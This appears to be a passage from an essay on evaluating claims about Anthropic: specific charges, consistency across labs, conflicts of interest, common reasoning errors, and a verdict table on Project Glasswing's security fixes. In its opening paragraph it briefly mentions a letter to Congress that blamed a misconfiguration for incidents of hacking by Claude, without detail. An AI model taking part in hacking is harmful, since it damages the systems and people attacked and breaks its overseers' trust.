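Specific charges are easier to answer and correct. In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the company's chips, computing deals and use of AI in research as ordinary business that predated its call for a slowdown, and its policy changes as necessary flexibility. But he accepted that Anthropic could have handled three matters better: the draft federal bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents of hacking by Claude.

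Amodei countered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including support for SB 53, strict filters against biological misuse, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices but thinks that other considerations forced several of them. Readers can investigate each item without first deciding whether Anthropic is good or bad. Subtracting one list from the other would be misleading, since a strong filter against biological weapons does not fix a weak bill.

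*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, also makes charges that call for different evidence. It alleges that investors have too much influence over Anthropic's governance, and how much is too much is partly a matter of judgement. It also alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed clauses restricting what former staff could say. Copies of the agreements could confirm or refute the second charge, but they would reveal little about investors' influence.

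A credible critic also applies the same standard to rival labs. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both labs called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to sell shares within one fortnight in June. The criticism that Anthropic warns about a race while taking part in it therefore also applies to OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing, but say they single it out because it alone claims to be a safety company. That claim is a fair reason to scrutinise Anthropic's advertising more closely, but not to think its models are more dangerous than those of a rival that promises less.

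Judging a lab by its own ideals avoids part of this problem. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, does this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He argues that if a lab's leaders cannot stop the race but think they can run it more safely, they have a duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances. Readers can ask whether Anthropic has done this even if they don't share Soares's views on AI. Amodei's public plan for slowing down counts in Anthropic's favour, but the leaked bill counts against it.

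Critics should state in advance what would change their minds. Schneier and Lie came close by listing the data they wanted. Ottenheimer asked for more evidence without saying how much would be enough, so Anthropic could publish a lot and still not know whether it had answered him. Mowshowitz set a clearer test when he promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at serious cost.

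Critics then have to revise their views when the evidence arrives. Glasswing's first terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reported that in May Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure rules. A company spokesperson told Reuters that partners had asked for the original restrictions, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to Amodei to object to such restrictions, though Anthropic seems to have begun telling partners about the change the week before his letter.

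Critics of the secrecy should have narrowed their objection after that, though they could still object that Anthropic decided who got access. OpenAI had also launched a competing programme, Daybreak, which weakened the claim that Anthropic controlled access to this kind of help but raised the same questions about selection and oversight. Williams and Freund of GovAI showed how to revise a judgement well when they published both their negative first reaction to Anthropic's new policy and their reasons for softening that reaction.

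### Conflicts of interest on both sides

Someone with a stake in a question can be right about it, but their opinion is weaker evidence if they would have given it whether or not it was true. In 2025 the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" while disclosing that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it (Fortune, 2025). He was right to disclose this, but his praise is weak evidence about Anthropic because investors have a strong reason to praise companies they own part of. Platformer's columnist disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic and then asked outside experts for their views, which helped readers more than disclosure alone. Stamos works for a security company, so he too may benefit when people worry about AI attacks.

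Partners in Glasswing have an interest in keeping their access, so a count of the flaws Cisco has fixed would be better evidence than its security chief's praise for the programme. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are informative because METR needs labs to cooperate with its reviews, and criticising them puts that cooperation at risk.

Critics may have products to sell, as VulnCheck does. Aisle, the security company whose tests Schneier and Lie cite against Anthropic's claims, also uses AI to find security flaws. Its results deserve attention if others can repeat them without giving the public models hints.

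Some signers of the November statement also have links to competitors. The list of signatories shows that Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and that Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts models that compete with Anthropic's. TechCrunch described Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as a safety adviser to xAI when it released Grok 4, but the list gives only his post at the Center. A past or unpaid role would matter much less than a current paid one, so a short note on his role would have helped.

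Critics who give something up to criticise a lab are more likely to be sincere. Jacob Coxon left a research job at Anthropic before speaking at a protest outside its headquarters, so his warnings are less likely to be self-interested, but a sincere person can still misjudge a risk. The same caution applies to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". His remark is useful evidence that Anthropic has lost some researchers' trust, but weak evidence of the risk itself, because his acquaintances are not a representative sample and he gives no reasons for their view.

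### Three common errors

Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are real even if Anthropic's motive was bad, so people who distrust the motive are wrong to dismiss the results, as they often do. A bad motive is still a good reason to check whether Anthropic chose flattering figures.

Supporters make the opposite mistake when they trust the whole company because of one good project. Success at finding browser flaws is weak evidence that Anthropic would pause a profitable model. The same applies to a good safety paper, which may come from researchers with no say over when the company releases a model.

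Critics can also treat every partial success as a sham. Glasswing's fix rate of about 12 per cent in open-source software is disappointing, but a sham programme would not have produced hundreds of patches. If a lab that fixes too little gets the same criticism as one that only pretends to fix anything, it has less reason to improve.

### A short verdict form

A written form helps prevent these errors because it keeps the findings separate and records how sure the judge is of each. It should begin with the decision at stake. The example below is for a foundation deciding whether to support repairs through Project Glasswing, and it uses evidence available on 5 December 2026. The confidence ratings and the conditions in the last row are matters of judgement.

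| Question | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic keep its promise? | Apparently, but it promised "up to" $100 million in credits, which almost any amount would satisfy | Moderate |
| Did the risk fall? | Yes: maintainers patched at least 629 open-source flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox | High that it fell, low on how much |
| Would this have happened anyway? | Much of it probably would have, some months later | Low |
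| Who can confirm the results? | Maintainers can confirm individual fixes, but most of the totals come from Anthropic | High |
| What did it cost Anthropic? | Some lost sales, offset by publicity and possible future customers | Low |
| What does it reveal about Anthropic's motives? | Slight evidence that it will accept costs for safety, and almost none about whether it would slow its most advanced research | Moderate |
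| What harm might it do? | It adds to volunteers' work, and attackers can study the patches; its effect on support for regulation is unknown | Low |
| What would change the verdict? | Better: by 22 May 2027, maintainers have patched 60 per cent of the valid serious flaws reported by May 2026. Worse: public models available in April 2026 find most of the same flaws in a fair test | Not applicable |

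The judge should also disclose any job, investment, funding or access that connects them to Anthropic or its competitors. The verdict can then be short: "Glasswing has made some widely used software safer, probably sooner than otherwise, and it has also been good publicity for Anthropic. It is worth supporting if the money pays for people to check and repair flaws. Its results do not justify relaxing outside checks on Anthropic's other work."
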